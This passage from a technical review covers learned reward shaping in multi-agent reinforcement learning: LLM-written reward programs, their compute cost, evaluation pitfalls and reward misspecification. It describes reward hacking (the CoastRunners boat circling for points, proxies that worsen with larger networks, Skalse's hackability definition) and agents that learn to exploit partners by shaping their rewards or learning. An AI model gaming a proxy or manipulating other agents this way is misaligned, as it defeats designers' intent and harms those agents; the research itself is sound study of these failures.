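Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the total of the planner's rewards and punishments fell towards zero, although cooperation still depended on them. At first the planner rewarded cooperation. Once the players usually cooperated, it switched to punishing defection, which was by then rare. A designer who looked only at the total might conclude that the planner was no longer necessary and switch it off.

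The planner could also add reward without taking it from either player. When Baumann and colleagues allowed it only to move reward from one player to the other, mutual cooperation fell to 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma and 69.2% in Stag Hunt. Moving reward between the players can't make mutual cooperation more attractive to both at once.

### Paying others to lose

An agent that can shape other agents' rewards can use this ability to exploit them. Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma. The LIO agent learned to defect and to reward its partner for cooperating, and their total task reward was about −3. The LIO agent's task reward was therefore about 0 and its partner's about −3, which is worse for the partner than the −2 it would get from mutual defection.

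How bad this is depends on what the payments represent. If they are something of value, like money, the partner is working for a wage. It accepts any payment slightly above 1, which leaves it barely better off than under mutual defection, while the LIO agent keeps nearly all the gain. If the payments are only numbers added to the partner's training signal, the LIO agent has trained it to act against its own task reward. The second description fits LIO's payments better, because the payer gives up so little and the recipient can't refuse them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that preventing such misuse is an open problem and suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some of the payments.

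Fixed rules have a similar weakness. DRIVE relies on agents to report honestly, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send false replies to penalize others unfairly.

Agents can exploit each other without payments. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models learned to influence how another model learned, using only their moves in simple repeated games. They exploited their partners in all three games tested, including the prisoner's dilemma. When partners initially tended to defect, the models had to spend longer encouraging them to cooperate before exploiting them.

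## Can language models write the shaping rewards?

Evolutionary and gradient-based methods adjust the numbers inside a reward whose form a person has fixed, such as a table of values for 13 events or a neural network. A language model can write the reward itself as a short program, including terms that nobody listed in advance. It can also draw on general knowledge about kitchens, battles or robots before any agent has earned a reward from the task.

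Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced the loop that most later methods follow. They used GPT-4:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define states and actions, but not the existing reward.
2. It writes 16 reward programs.
3. A standard algorithm trains a policy on each program, and the simulator scores each policy on the task itself.
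4. The language model receives the best program, its task score and the value of each reward term at several points in training. It then writes 16 new versions.

The values of the separate terms matter because a single score doesn't show why a reward failed. For example, a term that hardly changed during training may need rescaling. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds and repeated the search five times, for a total of 400 training runs per task.

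Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot. It beat rewards written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which they report that Eureka matched or beat the expert rewards. The expert rewards were a strong baseline, because the experts had designed the tasks and the training settings had been tuned for their rewards. But the comparison doesn't show how much the experts could have improved those rewards with 400 more training runs.

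Later methods mainly changed how the search uses earlier attempts. Eureka builds only on the best program of each batch, whereas *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges programs in a tree and explores its promising branches. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) found that a search of this kind still wasted most of its work, since 77% of 684 programs neither improved on the best one so far nor appeared in a later prompt. The paper's method, ARBO, saves every program, training curve and error message in files, and the language model chooses which files to read. With the same number of candidates, its success rate on ten two-handed robot tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of the competing methods, an easier standard than the best of them.

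### Compared with evolution and gradients

| | Population-based training | Outer gradient | Language-model loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Weights on listed rewards | Parameters of a weight or reward network | The reward program, including its terms |
| What it needs | A list of rewards and many agents training together | A differentiable reward, and an estimate of how it changes the policy | A task description, access to the simulator's code or variables, and usually a full training run per program |
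| What decides | Results of matches | The estimated slope of the task return | The task score of the trained policy |

This is still an outer loop, because the language model proposes rewards but they are selected by task score. Gradients are zero until some agent has earned a task reward, whereas a language model can write a plausible reward before the first success. The drawback is that each reward program usually requires training a policy from scratch, while agents in population-based training inherit what others have learned.

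People can also read the winning program and may spot a term that rewards the wrong thing. But as Bahrpeyma points out, readable code can still contain badly scaled terms, unintended incentives at the end of an episode, or loops in which an agent collects reward forever. Choosing the program with the best score doesn't rule out these faults, and after a short training run the best score may be partly luck.

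### A kitchen where both cooks need credit

The clearest evidence on teams comes from *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026), whose tests include Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the cooks, and one must pass ingredients to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the task reward of 20, but the cooks can start cooking with fewer.

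The game's built-in shaping rewards only the cook who acts, giving 3 for putting an ingredient into a pot, 3 for picking up a useful dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. Agents trained with this reward delivered 407 soups in 150 episodes. All were worthless, and 386 contained a single onion.

Urgun and Gungor gave the language model GPT-6.1 Sol a diagnostic program designed for the task. It replays recorded situations and compares the reward for acting with the reward for standing still. The language model used these measurements to repair the reward:

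| Reward program | Extra reward for picking up a worthless soup | Task return in one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | +5.00 | 2.0 |
| With penalties for worthless soups | −0.50 | 0.0 |
| With shared credit for useful ingredients | +0.01 | 110.7 |
| With a slight loss for worthless soups | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| With credit to the supplier for a valid soup as well | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Penalties alone stopped the worthless soups, but the cooks then delivered nothing. They learned to cooperate only after the reward also gave the supplier credit for ingredients that its partner put into the pot.

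Urgun and Gungor then trained new agents on the selected rewards, with five random seeds per condition. They also used a second kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook has a complete set of supplies, and Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must collect food together. These are the average task returns, with a maximum of 1 in foraging:

| Reward | Forced Coordination | Asymmetric Advantages | Foraging |
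|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| Hand-written | 65.6 | 194.8 | 0.66 |
| Loop in the style of Eureka | 65.1 | 345.3 | 0.74 |
| Language model with tools | 37.3 | 372.1 | 0.75 |
| Language model with tools and diagnostics | 87.2 | 380.4 | 0.88 |

The hand-written reward in the kitchens was the built-in shaping reward split equally between the cooks. In Forced Coordination, the Eureka-style search started from this reward, while the other two searches started from the built-in version that produced worthless soups. This worse start may partly explain the low score without diagnostics. It also makes the success with diagnostics more impressive, though people supplied much of the necessary knowledge when they chose what to measure.

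The winning program's lead in Forced Coordination is less certain than the table suggests. Its return fell from 128.7 in the search to 87.2 with new seeds, as often happens after choosing the best of several noisy results. When Urgun and Gungor doubled the training time, its lead over the Eureka-style reward shrank from 22.1 to 4.9, and the 95% confidence intervals for its lead over each of the three alternatives tested included zero. Each search ran only once per task, so another run might have found a better or worse program.

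A separate experiment gives stronger evidence about who should receive the credit. The selected reward gave the cook 4.5 and the supplier 1.5 when an ingredient was put into the pot. Urgun and Gungor gave the cook all 6 instead, leaving the team's total shaping reward unchanged. The task return fell from about 68 to 0.4, and useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. Performance collapsed in the same way under the hand-written reward when the acting cook received all the credit. This effect requires a learning algorithm that keeps each agent's reward separate, because an algorithm that trains on the team's total couldn't distinguish the two versions.

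### One reward for unfamiliar scenarios

Most such searches design and test a reward in the same scenario. *GARDEN* tests whether one program also works in scenarios that the language model didn't see while writing it. GPT-6.1 Sol developed programs on three scenarios in each of two games, Overcooked and a combat game called SMAX. The model could inspect code and recorded play, write its own analyses and request trial training runs.

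In one kitchen, the language model's analysis showed that the second pot had stayed empty for eight whole episodes. A revised reward led the cooks to use both pots, and average deliveries rose from nine to twelve. In a battle of five soldiers against six, agents trained on an early draft of the reward won 22 of 256 games. The language model examined their missed chances to fire, removed the penalties for individual deaths and revised several other terms. Agents trained on the new draft won 238 games.

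The program with the best task results across the three scenarios then served, unchanged, to train new teams in two other scenarios. These are the win rates in SMAX over ten seeds:

| Reward | 10 soldiers against 11 | Random teams of 10 | Requests to the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 27.3% | 74.6% | None |
| Loop in the style of Eureka | 87.6% | 70.8% | 18 |
| Fixed set of diagnostics | 91.2% | 77.1% | 18 |
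| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% | 155 |

GARDEN's reward for Overcooked also raised task returns by 58.2% and 52.5% in two new kitchens. These results are good evidence that a generated reward can transfer, since the new teams learned from scratch. They are weaker evidence for GARDEN's search method. All three generated rewards greatly improved on the built-in shaping in the first battle, and with only one search per method, we can't tell which method would usually do best. The built-in shaping may also have been an unusually weak baseline in the kitchens, because its weight stayed constant, whereas the standard Overcooked setup fades it out during training.

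### Other ways to divide the credit

A language model can judge agents' actions instead of writing code. In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to compare the situations before and after an action from one agent's point of view. For one task, the prompt told the model to assume that the teammate would take its best action, because otherwise the model might favour an agent that waits to see what the other does. A small network learned to score situations in line with these comparisons, and each agent's reward was the change in its score.

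They tested the method with three seeds on two grid games with two agents each and on Pistonball, where five pistons push a ball. The baselines were MAPPO, QMIX and VDN, which is similar to QMIX. With comparisons from GPT-4o, agents reached the best return in the grid games within about 250,000 steps, before the baselines did. QMIX and VDN learned much faster later on, after the runs with language-model rewards had ended, so the advantage was in early speed. A simple hand-written ranking rule worked about as well as GPT-4o. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving each agent its own frequent feedback, which doesn't always require a language model.

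The rewards resemble potential-based shaping, except that an agent that stands still receives zero even if a teammate's move changes its score. Gains and losses therefore don't always cancel. Suppose an agent earns 2 by raising its score from 3 to 5, then waits while a teammate's move lowers the score back to 3. The agent loses nothing and can earn the same 2 again.

Several other methods give language models a wider role. In *LAMARL* (2025), a language model writes both a reward and an initial policy for teams of robots. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), this made learning 185.9% more sample-efficient on average, and the tests included real robots assembling into shapes. The initial policy may account for part of that gain. *LERO* (2025) evolves the agents' observations along with their rewards. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) revises the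 reward as the team's failures change during training, which improved learning in Level-Based Foraging. In *QLLM* (2025), the language model writes a function that assigns credit to the agents, replacing the network that QMIX trains.

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that designers will be able to describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language instead of writing rewards by hand. The kitchen experiments support the more modest claim that language models can write useful team rewards. In Forced Coordination, however, the reward written by the language model without the diagnostics did worse than the hand-written one.

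### Potentials learned from pictures

Reward code generated by a language model can change which policies are optimal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, try to avoid this by learning a potential function instead. They test the method on single-agent tasks, such as opening a microwave with a simulated robot arm, where the task reward comes only once the object is in place.

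Every 4,000 steps, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judges which image in each of 20 pairs of camera images is closer to the goal. A network then learns a score for each image, using the same formula that ARMS uses to rank trajectories. The scores stay below 0.9, less than the task reward of 1, and the potential is zero in terminal states, so mistaken judgements should slow learning without changing the optimal policies.

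Agents with the learned potential did better than agents with the sparse reward alone across seven tasks, with five runs on each, although only slightly better on two. Using the judgements directly as an extra reward interfered with learning on three tasks. The judgements were often poor, with accuracy ranging from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%. One of the two vision-language models picked the second image at least 80% of the time, even though each pair appeared in both orders.

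Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model's comparisons with exact ones and made a chosen share of them wrong. Agents learned faster when more of the comparisons were correct, but even agents trained with only wrong comparisons eventually outperformed agents without shaping. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a change in exploration, as with Devlin and Kudenko's random potentials in the coordination game.

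Müller and Kudenko rely on Devlin and Kudenko's theorem about changing potentials because their potential changes throughout training. But their program also recomputes the shaping rewards of past steps in the replay buffer, and Bahrpeyma can't tell from their description how it does this. Updating only one of the two scores in each saved step would break the cancellation. Updating both would give the learner a series of fixed problems, which the theorem doesn't cover.

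The published pseudocode recomputes the whole shaping reward with the updated network, which suggests that the program updates both scores. Each problem in the series would then have the same optimal policies as the task. The argument still lacks a proof that the learner reaches one of these policies while the potential keeps changing, and Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes may hinder convergence. Bahrpeyma therefore leaves their claim open. The review also found no method that both selects added rewards by measured return and preserves optimal policies exactly.

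### When the learners are language models

The agents in a team may be language models. One might propose a line of reasoning and another write the final answer, with a reward only if the answer is correct. Liu, Liang and colleagues, in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treat such agents as a cooperative team, which avoids designing a complex reward for each one. But a shared reward doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses this by estimating each agent's effect on the result, much like a difference reward.

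Shapley values offer another way to divide the reward. Each agent's share is the average of what it adds to the team over every order in which the agents could join. Suppose the answering agent succeeds 40% of the time alone, the reasoning agent never does, and together they succeed 70% of the time. The answering agent adds 0.4 if it joins first and 0.7 if it joins second, so its share is 0.55. The reasoning agent adds 0 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its share is 0.15. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a system that adds such shares to the team's reward, along with rewards for using tools well. For larger teams, the system estimates the shares from a sample.

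How the training algorithm scales rewards also matters. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The same survey reports that plain GRPO can become unstable with several agents, and that scaling each agent's results separately restored convergence. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes M-GRPO, which compares the results of different team line-ups to estimate each agent's contribution, then compares attempts by the same agent to decide which to reinforce.

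## Does learned shaping speed training once its own cost is counted?

Eureka needed 400 training runs to find a reward for one task, but the learning curve of an agent trained on that reward shows only the last run. A claim that learned shaping speeds up training can refer to three different measures:

1. The steps that one agent needs to reach a given skill.
2. The total steps across all agents and outer-loop runs, including the failures.
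3. The time that people spend on writing and tuning rewards.

A method can easily improve the first measure and worsen the second.

### Counting every agent

Jaderberg and colleagues report two billion training steps for each Capture the Flag agent, so the 30 agents took 60 billion steps in total. Each step lasted four frames of the game, which makes 240 billion frames, or about 127 years of play.

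Petrenko and colleagues trained eight Doom agents for 2.5 billion frames each, or 20 billion in all. Each action lasted only two frames, so the agents made 10 billion decisions. Capture the Flag therefore took 12 times as many frames as Doom, but only 6 times as many decisions.

Neither total measures elapsed training time, because a population trains in parallel. Capture the Flag ran on 1,920 game processes at once. The Doom population needed only one server with 36 processor cores and four graphics cards. The training program peaked at about 147,000 frames per second on a simpler Doom task. At that speed, 20 billion frames would take 38 hours, though duels between agents probably ran more slowly.

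The whole total also shouldn't be attributed to the evolved rewards, since the population supplied teammates and opponents too. The population with fixed Quake points had the same overhead and did worse at collecting flags. If a designer needs a population anyway, evolving the reward weights adds almost no steps. But the comparison with a single agent playing itself is uneven. If that agent also trained for two billion steps, the population had 30 times its experience. The researchers could have used the same total to train 30 self-play agents with different reward tables and kept the best one.

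### The cost of a search

Other methods use their compute on repeated training runs. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tuned reward weights together with settings such as the learning rate. Each search had a budget of 80 or 133 full training runs, depending on the algorithm. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, trained a small language model to write reward formulas for training a second language model. For a text game about household tasks, their method, DERL, ran 16 rounds with eight formulas each. Each formula was used to train a model for 40 epochs (passes through the training tasks), and the final model then trained for 100.

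| Method | One training run | Whole search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag population | 2 billion steps | 60 billion steps | 30 |
| Doom population | 2.5 billion frames | 20 billion frames | 8 |
| LIRPG on one Atari game | 50 million steps | Up to 1.2 billion steps | Up to 24 |
| GERS | 30 million steps | 490 million steps | 16 |
| DERL | 100 epochs | 5,120 epochs | 51 |
| Tuning by Dierkes and colleagues | 1 run | 80 or 133 runs | 80 or 133 |
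| Eureka | 1 run | 400 runs | 400 |

By the second measure, gradient methods appear to need little extra experience because they can reuse the policy's own experience to adjust the reward, though each update takes more computation. But choosing the outer loop's settings also requires a search. The entry for LIRPG assumes that all 24 combinations of its settings were trained in full.

A search can reduce total training time if designers use its reward many times. If the search takes *C* steps and each later run saves *s* steps, the savings equal the search time after *C*/*s* runs. In the household game, most models with simpler rewards trained for 150 epochs, so DERL's final run saved 50. At that rate, it would take about 100 runs to recover the time spent on the search. The main benefit was a better model, which completed 65.0% of tasks of unfamiliar types, compared with 29.7% for a model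 trained only on success or failure.

One version of DERL reduces the training needed by using an idea from population-based training. In each round, all eight candidates start from the best model of the previous round instead of from scratch, so the whole search takes only as much training as eight full runs. Cheng and colleagues then trained a fresh model on the winning rewards in their original order, and it completed 76.4% of the unfamiliar tasks. The shorter search therefore found a better schedule of rewards, which could be reused without repeating the search.

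The third measure, human time, is the hardest to judge because papers on learned shaping seldom report working hours. Learned shaping also changes the design work rather than eliminating it. For Capture the Flag, people listed the 13 events and chose the sign of each reward. Dierkes and colleagues derived the range of each weight from its default value, arguing that designers roughly know how important a term is but struggle to find exact ratios. DERL's formulas for the household game combine success with step scores from an earlier hand-designed reward, so Cheng and colleagues claim only that DERL requires no more human labour than that reward did.

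### Why shaping can save experience at all

A good hint about where reward lies lets a learner skip part of the environment. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They start from an algorithm that explores by adding a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. The designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(*s*) of the best return available from each state. The true best return, V*(*s*), may be higher than the estimate, but by no more than a known factor β:

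$$V^*(s) \le \beta\,\tilde V(s)$$

The algorithm scales the exploration bonus by the estimate Ṽ, so it doesn't explore as if every state might be worth the maximum. It also caps its own estimate for each state at βṼ.

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a maze, where the best route leads left and earns 10. The designer's estimate for the state on the right is 4, and β is 2, so the agent can earn at most 2 × 4 = 8 by going right. The algorithm's optimistic estimate for the left turn stays at 10 or above, while its estimate for the right turn falls towards 8. Once the estimate for the right turn drops below the one for the left, the agent stops turning right and never explores the states that lie only in that direction. If the designer's estimate had been 6, the cap would have been 12, and shaping alone could not have ruled out the right turn.

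The theorem bounds the learner's regret, which is the return it loses over *T* episodes by not playing optimally from the start. Without constants and some logarithms, the bound is

$$\text{Regret}(T) \;\lesssim\; H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}\;+\;C\log T$$

Here *H* is the number of steps in an episode, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $S_{\text{remain}}$ is the set of states that shaping can't rule out. *C* accounts for the regret from ruling out the others. Without shaping, the total number of states appears under the square root, and *H*² replaces HβṼ_max. For large *T*, halving the number of remaining states halves the number of episodes that the bound requires for a given average regret.

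In small mazes, shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal at one end, because it could ignore the half leading away from the goal. It helped much less when the agent started at the opposite end, since all exploration led towards the goal. Gupta and colleagues made their shaping estimates by randomly distorting the true best returns, which they could compute only because they had already solved the mazes. The theorem also takes the estimates as given, so it doesn't count the training needed to learn them. It applies to an algorithm that uses the estimates as caps and bonus sizes, whereas most methods in practice add a shaping reward to the task reward.

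The main difficulty with several learners is that the theorem assumes a single learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. Suppose an agent playing football finds that long shots are worth at most 0.3 against the current defenders, while dribbling is worth 0.5, so it stops taking long shots. The defenders then learn to crowd around the dribbler, which raises the value of a long shot to 0.6. The old estimate no longer satisfies the theorem's condition, and the agent no longer takes the long shots that would reveal the change.

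If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the theorem can apply to one agent that learns a best response. It doesn't bound the time that all the agents need to reach an equilibrium, or establish which one they will reach. A central learner that controls a whole team avoids having teammates whose policies change, but it must choose among far more actions. Four agents with ten actions each have 10,000 joint actions.

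### Tuning the reward that loses

A fair test gives the hand-set reward the same tuning budget as the learned one. Dierkes and colleagues show why this matters. In a game where a probe has to land on a platform, the best weight for distance depended strongly on settings such as the learning rate. A weight that looks bad may only need a different learning rate. These are the median scores on a simulated humanoid, with two common algorithms (PPO and SAC), and on a robot arm that wipes a table:

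| What the search tuned | Humanoid, PPO | Humanoid, SAC | Wiping, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,196 | 3,273 | 101 |
| Reward weights | 4,464 | 5,284 | 108 |
| Other settings | 4,826 | 4,881 | 132 |
| Both, with random reward weights | 5,112 | 5,913 | 134 |
| Both, with an optimiser | 5,433 | 6,033 | 136 |

Comparison with an untuned baseline would have greatly overstated the benefit of learned weights. On the wiping task, tuning the weights and the other settings together raised the score from 101 to 136, but tuning only the other settings raised it to 132. Choosing the weights at random while the optimiser tuned the other settings also came close to optimising both. With SAC on the humanoid, it gave about 90% of the improvement.

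The results from Cheng and colleagues are more favourable to learning. They compared three ways to propose rewards for training a language model on school mathematics problems, all with the same search budget. The final models solved 79.2% of the problems with a trained proposer, 77.2% with GPT-4o and 76.5% with random search. A model trained only on correct answers, without a search, solved 75.8%.

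Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Random search draws all its formulas from the untrained proposer, and DERL does the same in its first round. The average scores in that round were 76.1% for random search and 75.1% for DERL, so that gap must be due to chance. GPT-4o's 0.7-point lead over random search therefore means little. DERL's average rose by 3.2 points during its search, which is harder to explain by chance.

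The main multi-agent results lack such controls. The fixed reward in the Capture the Flag paper consists of the game's default points, although one figure labels it "hand tuned". Many comparisons in cooperative games likewise use a benchmark's built-in shaping, which nobody had tuned for the algorithm under test.

### Seeds, maps and opponents

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning. A third gave no measure of uncertainty, and about 40% of those from 2021 never removed parts of a new method to see which ones mattered. Reported results for QMIX on the same StarCraft battle varied widely, even between papers that used the same game version and training length.

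The choice of battles can also change which method performs best. QMIX beat VDN over the 14 battles in the original StarCraft study. When Gorsane and colleagues kept only six of them, two from each level of difficulty, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. The published comparison for LIIR used four battles and the one for LIGS used five, so a different selection might have changed their rankings too.

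Gorsane and colleagues recommend ten independent training runs, 32 test episodes at each checkpoint, 95% confidence intervals, and baselines "tuned fairly with the same compute budget". Later audits suggest that habits changed slowly:

- Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, found most of the same problems in 29 papers from 2022. They also point out that a team can solve the original StarCraft battles by memorising what to do at each time step.
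- *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL* (2024) covers agents that learn from recorded play. Simple baselines beat several supposedly leading methods in most cases.
- *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) reports that leading methods can do worse than standard ones on a wider range of cooperative tasks.

None of these audits is about shaping in particular, but learned-shaping papers use many of the same benchmarks and baselines.

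Luck affects both the search for a learned reward and the training that follows. Dierkes and colleagues accounted for both by repeating each search five times and training ten new agents on each result. Urgun and Gungor's kitchen experiments used five training runs per reward and *GARDEN* used ten, but each reward came from a single search. LIGS used three runs per battle. The eight Doom agents don't count as eight repetitions, since they played and copied one another.

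Testing under unfamiliar conditions has a better record, since FTW, *GARDEN* and ARMS were all evaluated partly on maps or scenarios new to the agents or to the reward search. Tests in competitive games also need opponents from outside the training population, because agents that improve together can share a weakness.

### When a simple baseline is enough

The evidence that learned shaping saves steps per agent is strongest when the task reward is rare or late and the shaping carries useful information. The evidence that it saves total steps is much weaker. A total saving is most plausible when one learned reward serves many later runs, as *GARDEN*'s could, or when the designer would train a population anyway. The results from Capture the Flag and Doom show that whole systems work, but not how much training the evolved weights saved.

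When the task reward arrives at every step, training without learned shaping is a sensible first choice, since ARMS had no advantage there. If the only question is how much weight to give one shaping term, a few runs with different weights will probably be enough.

For a longer list of weights, random search is a strong first baseline. If one in ten settings is good enough, 22 random draws have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. At that rate, the 30 random tables that the Capture the Flag population began with would have had a 96% chance. The number of draws needed doesn't depend directly on the number of weights, but good settings usually become rarer as the list grows, and noisy training makes them harder to recognise.

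Not every candidate reward needs a full training run. *ORSO* (2024) treats choosing among candidates as a bandit problem, like dividing a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. It trains policies on several rewards and gives more of the remaining budget to those that do well on the task. Because results change as the policies learn, it has to keep exploring rewards that start slowly. It found rewards as good as those of experts, and sometimes better, with up to eight times less computation.

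## How can shaping change the behaviour the designer intended?

A shaping reward can speed up training and still lead to behaviour that the designer didn't want. An outer loop can correct shaping that conflicts with the task reward, but four other failures can survive it:

- The task reward leaves out something the designer wants, so even a perfect outer loop selects the wrong behaviour.
- The outer loop picks a shaping reward that works only with its own algorithm, maps, opponents or training time.
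- The agents learn a goal that matches the task during training, and keep pursuing it after conditions change.
- The agents adapt to one another and settle into a habit that nobody wanted.

### When the task reward leaves something out

In the video game CoastRunners, players try to win a boat race, but they score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on these points. It found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

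An outer loop might have prevented this, depending on what it measured. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward for the real task of finishing the race. On this reading, an outer loop that scored agents by their finishing times could have lowered the weight on the targets. But OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed that the points reflected the aim of the race. An outer loop built on the same assumption would have scored agents by their points and favoured whatever shaping led them to the lagoon soonest.

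Reward shaping produced unintended behaviour during the development of Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that beat four of the world's best players of the racing game Gran Turismo in October 2021. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the researchers tuned its reward by hand. When the main reward was for progress along the track, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent instead of overtaking it, because following earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents. An outer loop that adjusted the reward based on race results could have found a similar fix, because a car that only follows never wins.

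Fair driving was a harder problem because human stewards use context to decide which collisions deserve a penalty. The game's signal to the agent shows only that cars have touched, not whose fault it was. When Wurman and colleagues tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting driving much too aggressive. For the final races, the researchers therefore penalised every collision involving the agent, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for collisions that were probably unacceptable. On the fastest track, simply raising the general penalty made the agent very timid.

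If an outer loop had tuned these penalties using only finishing positions in simulated races without stewards, it would not have favoured a clean pass over a shove that gained the same place. It might have kept some penalty, since crashes also slow the agent down, but only as much as helped the agent finish ahead.

### Stronger agents can find worse solutions

A proxy is a reward that stands in for what the designer really wants, as the points did in CoastRunners. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks. They trained agents on each proxy with neural networks of very different sizes, then measured the true reward:

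| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall with larger networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Too little weight on health | No |
| COVID-19 policy | No political cost | Yes |
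| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | An added penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood sugar control | Health risk in place of cost | Yes |

In four of the five harmful cases, behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size. In the traffic task with average speed, for example, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway from a side road. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger ones stopped it on the side road.

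Suppose ten cars on the motorway drive at 30 metres per second, but slow to 25 if another car merges. If that car merges and drives at 25, the average speed of all eleven is 25. If it stops before merging, the average is (10 × 30 + 0)/11 = 27.3. The proxy, average speed, is therefore higher when the car stops, although that car never arrives.

The proxy and the true reward were usually clearly positively correlated, even when training on the proxy did harm, so a designer who compared the two on early play might have found nothing wrong. Longer training could also expose a fault. In Riverraid, the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but with more training steps the true reward rose and then fell.

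The count of five depends on what Pan and colleagues chose as the true reward. In the blood sugar task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. The researchers counted this as a failure because they took the view of a patient who needs the cheapest treatment. A patient with other priorities might prefer the larger network's treatment.

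### When is a proxy impossible to hack?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving a policy on a proxy could make it worse on the true reward. They call two rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

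One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot chooses a fixed set of rooms. It ignores the kitchen but never ranks a set of rooms above one with a higher true reward.

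This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the whole house with a probability of 1/6 and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy for attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Whole house with probability 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Kitchen only | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two rewards now disagree, so the proxy is hackable. The same construction works for almost any proxy. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A robot can mix these two policies in any proportion by flipping a weighted coin at the start. Cleaning only the kitchen has the same true reward as a mixture with a 1/3 chance of the best policy, but the same proxy reward as the worst policy. A mixture with a smaller chance of the best policy, such as 1/6, therefore has a lower true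 reward than cleaning only the kitchen but a higher proxy reward. To rule this out, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, which means that both rewards rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues proved a similar result for policies that choose their action probabilities separately in each state. If those probabilities can take any value, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same return. This remains true when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered. But for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that does neither, as in the attic and bedroom example.

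Potential-based shaping meets the strict condition for an agent that faces fixed opponents, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most learned shaping doesn't meet this condition. For example, an evolved weight on picking up the flag changes how policies rank, so the shaped reward is hackable with respect to winning.

However, a reward counts as "hackable" if a bad trade exists, even if training never finds it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition may be too strict. A dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if some policy solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, although no robot would come across that policy while learning to wash dishes.

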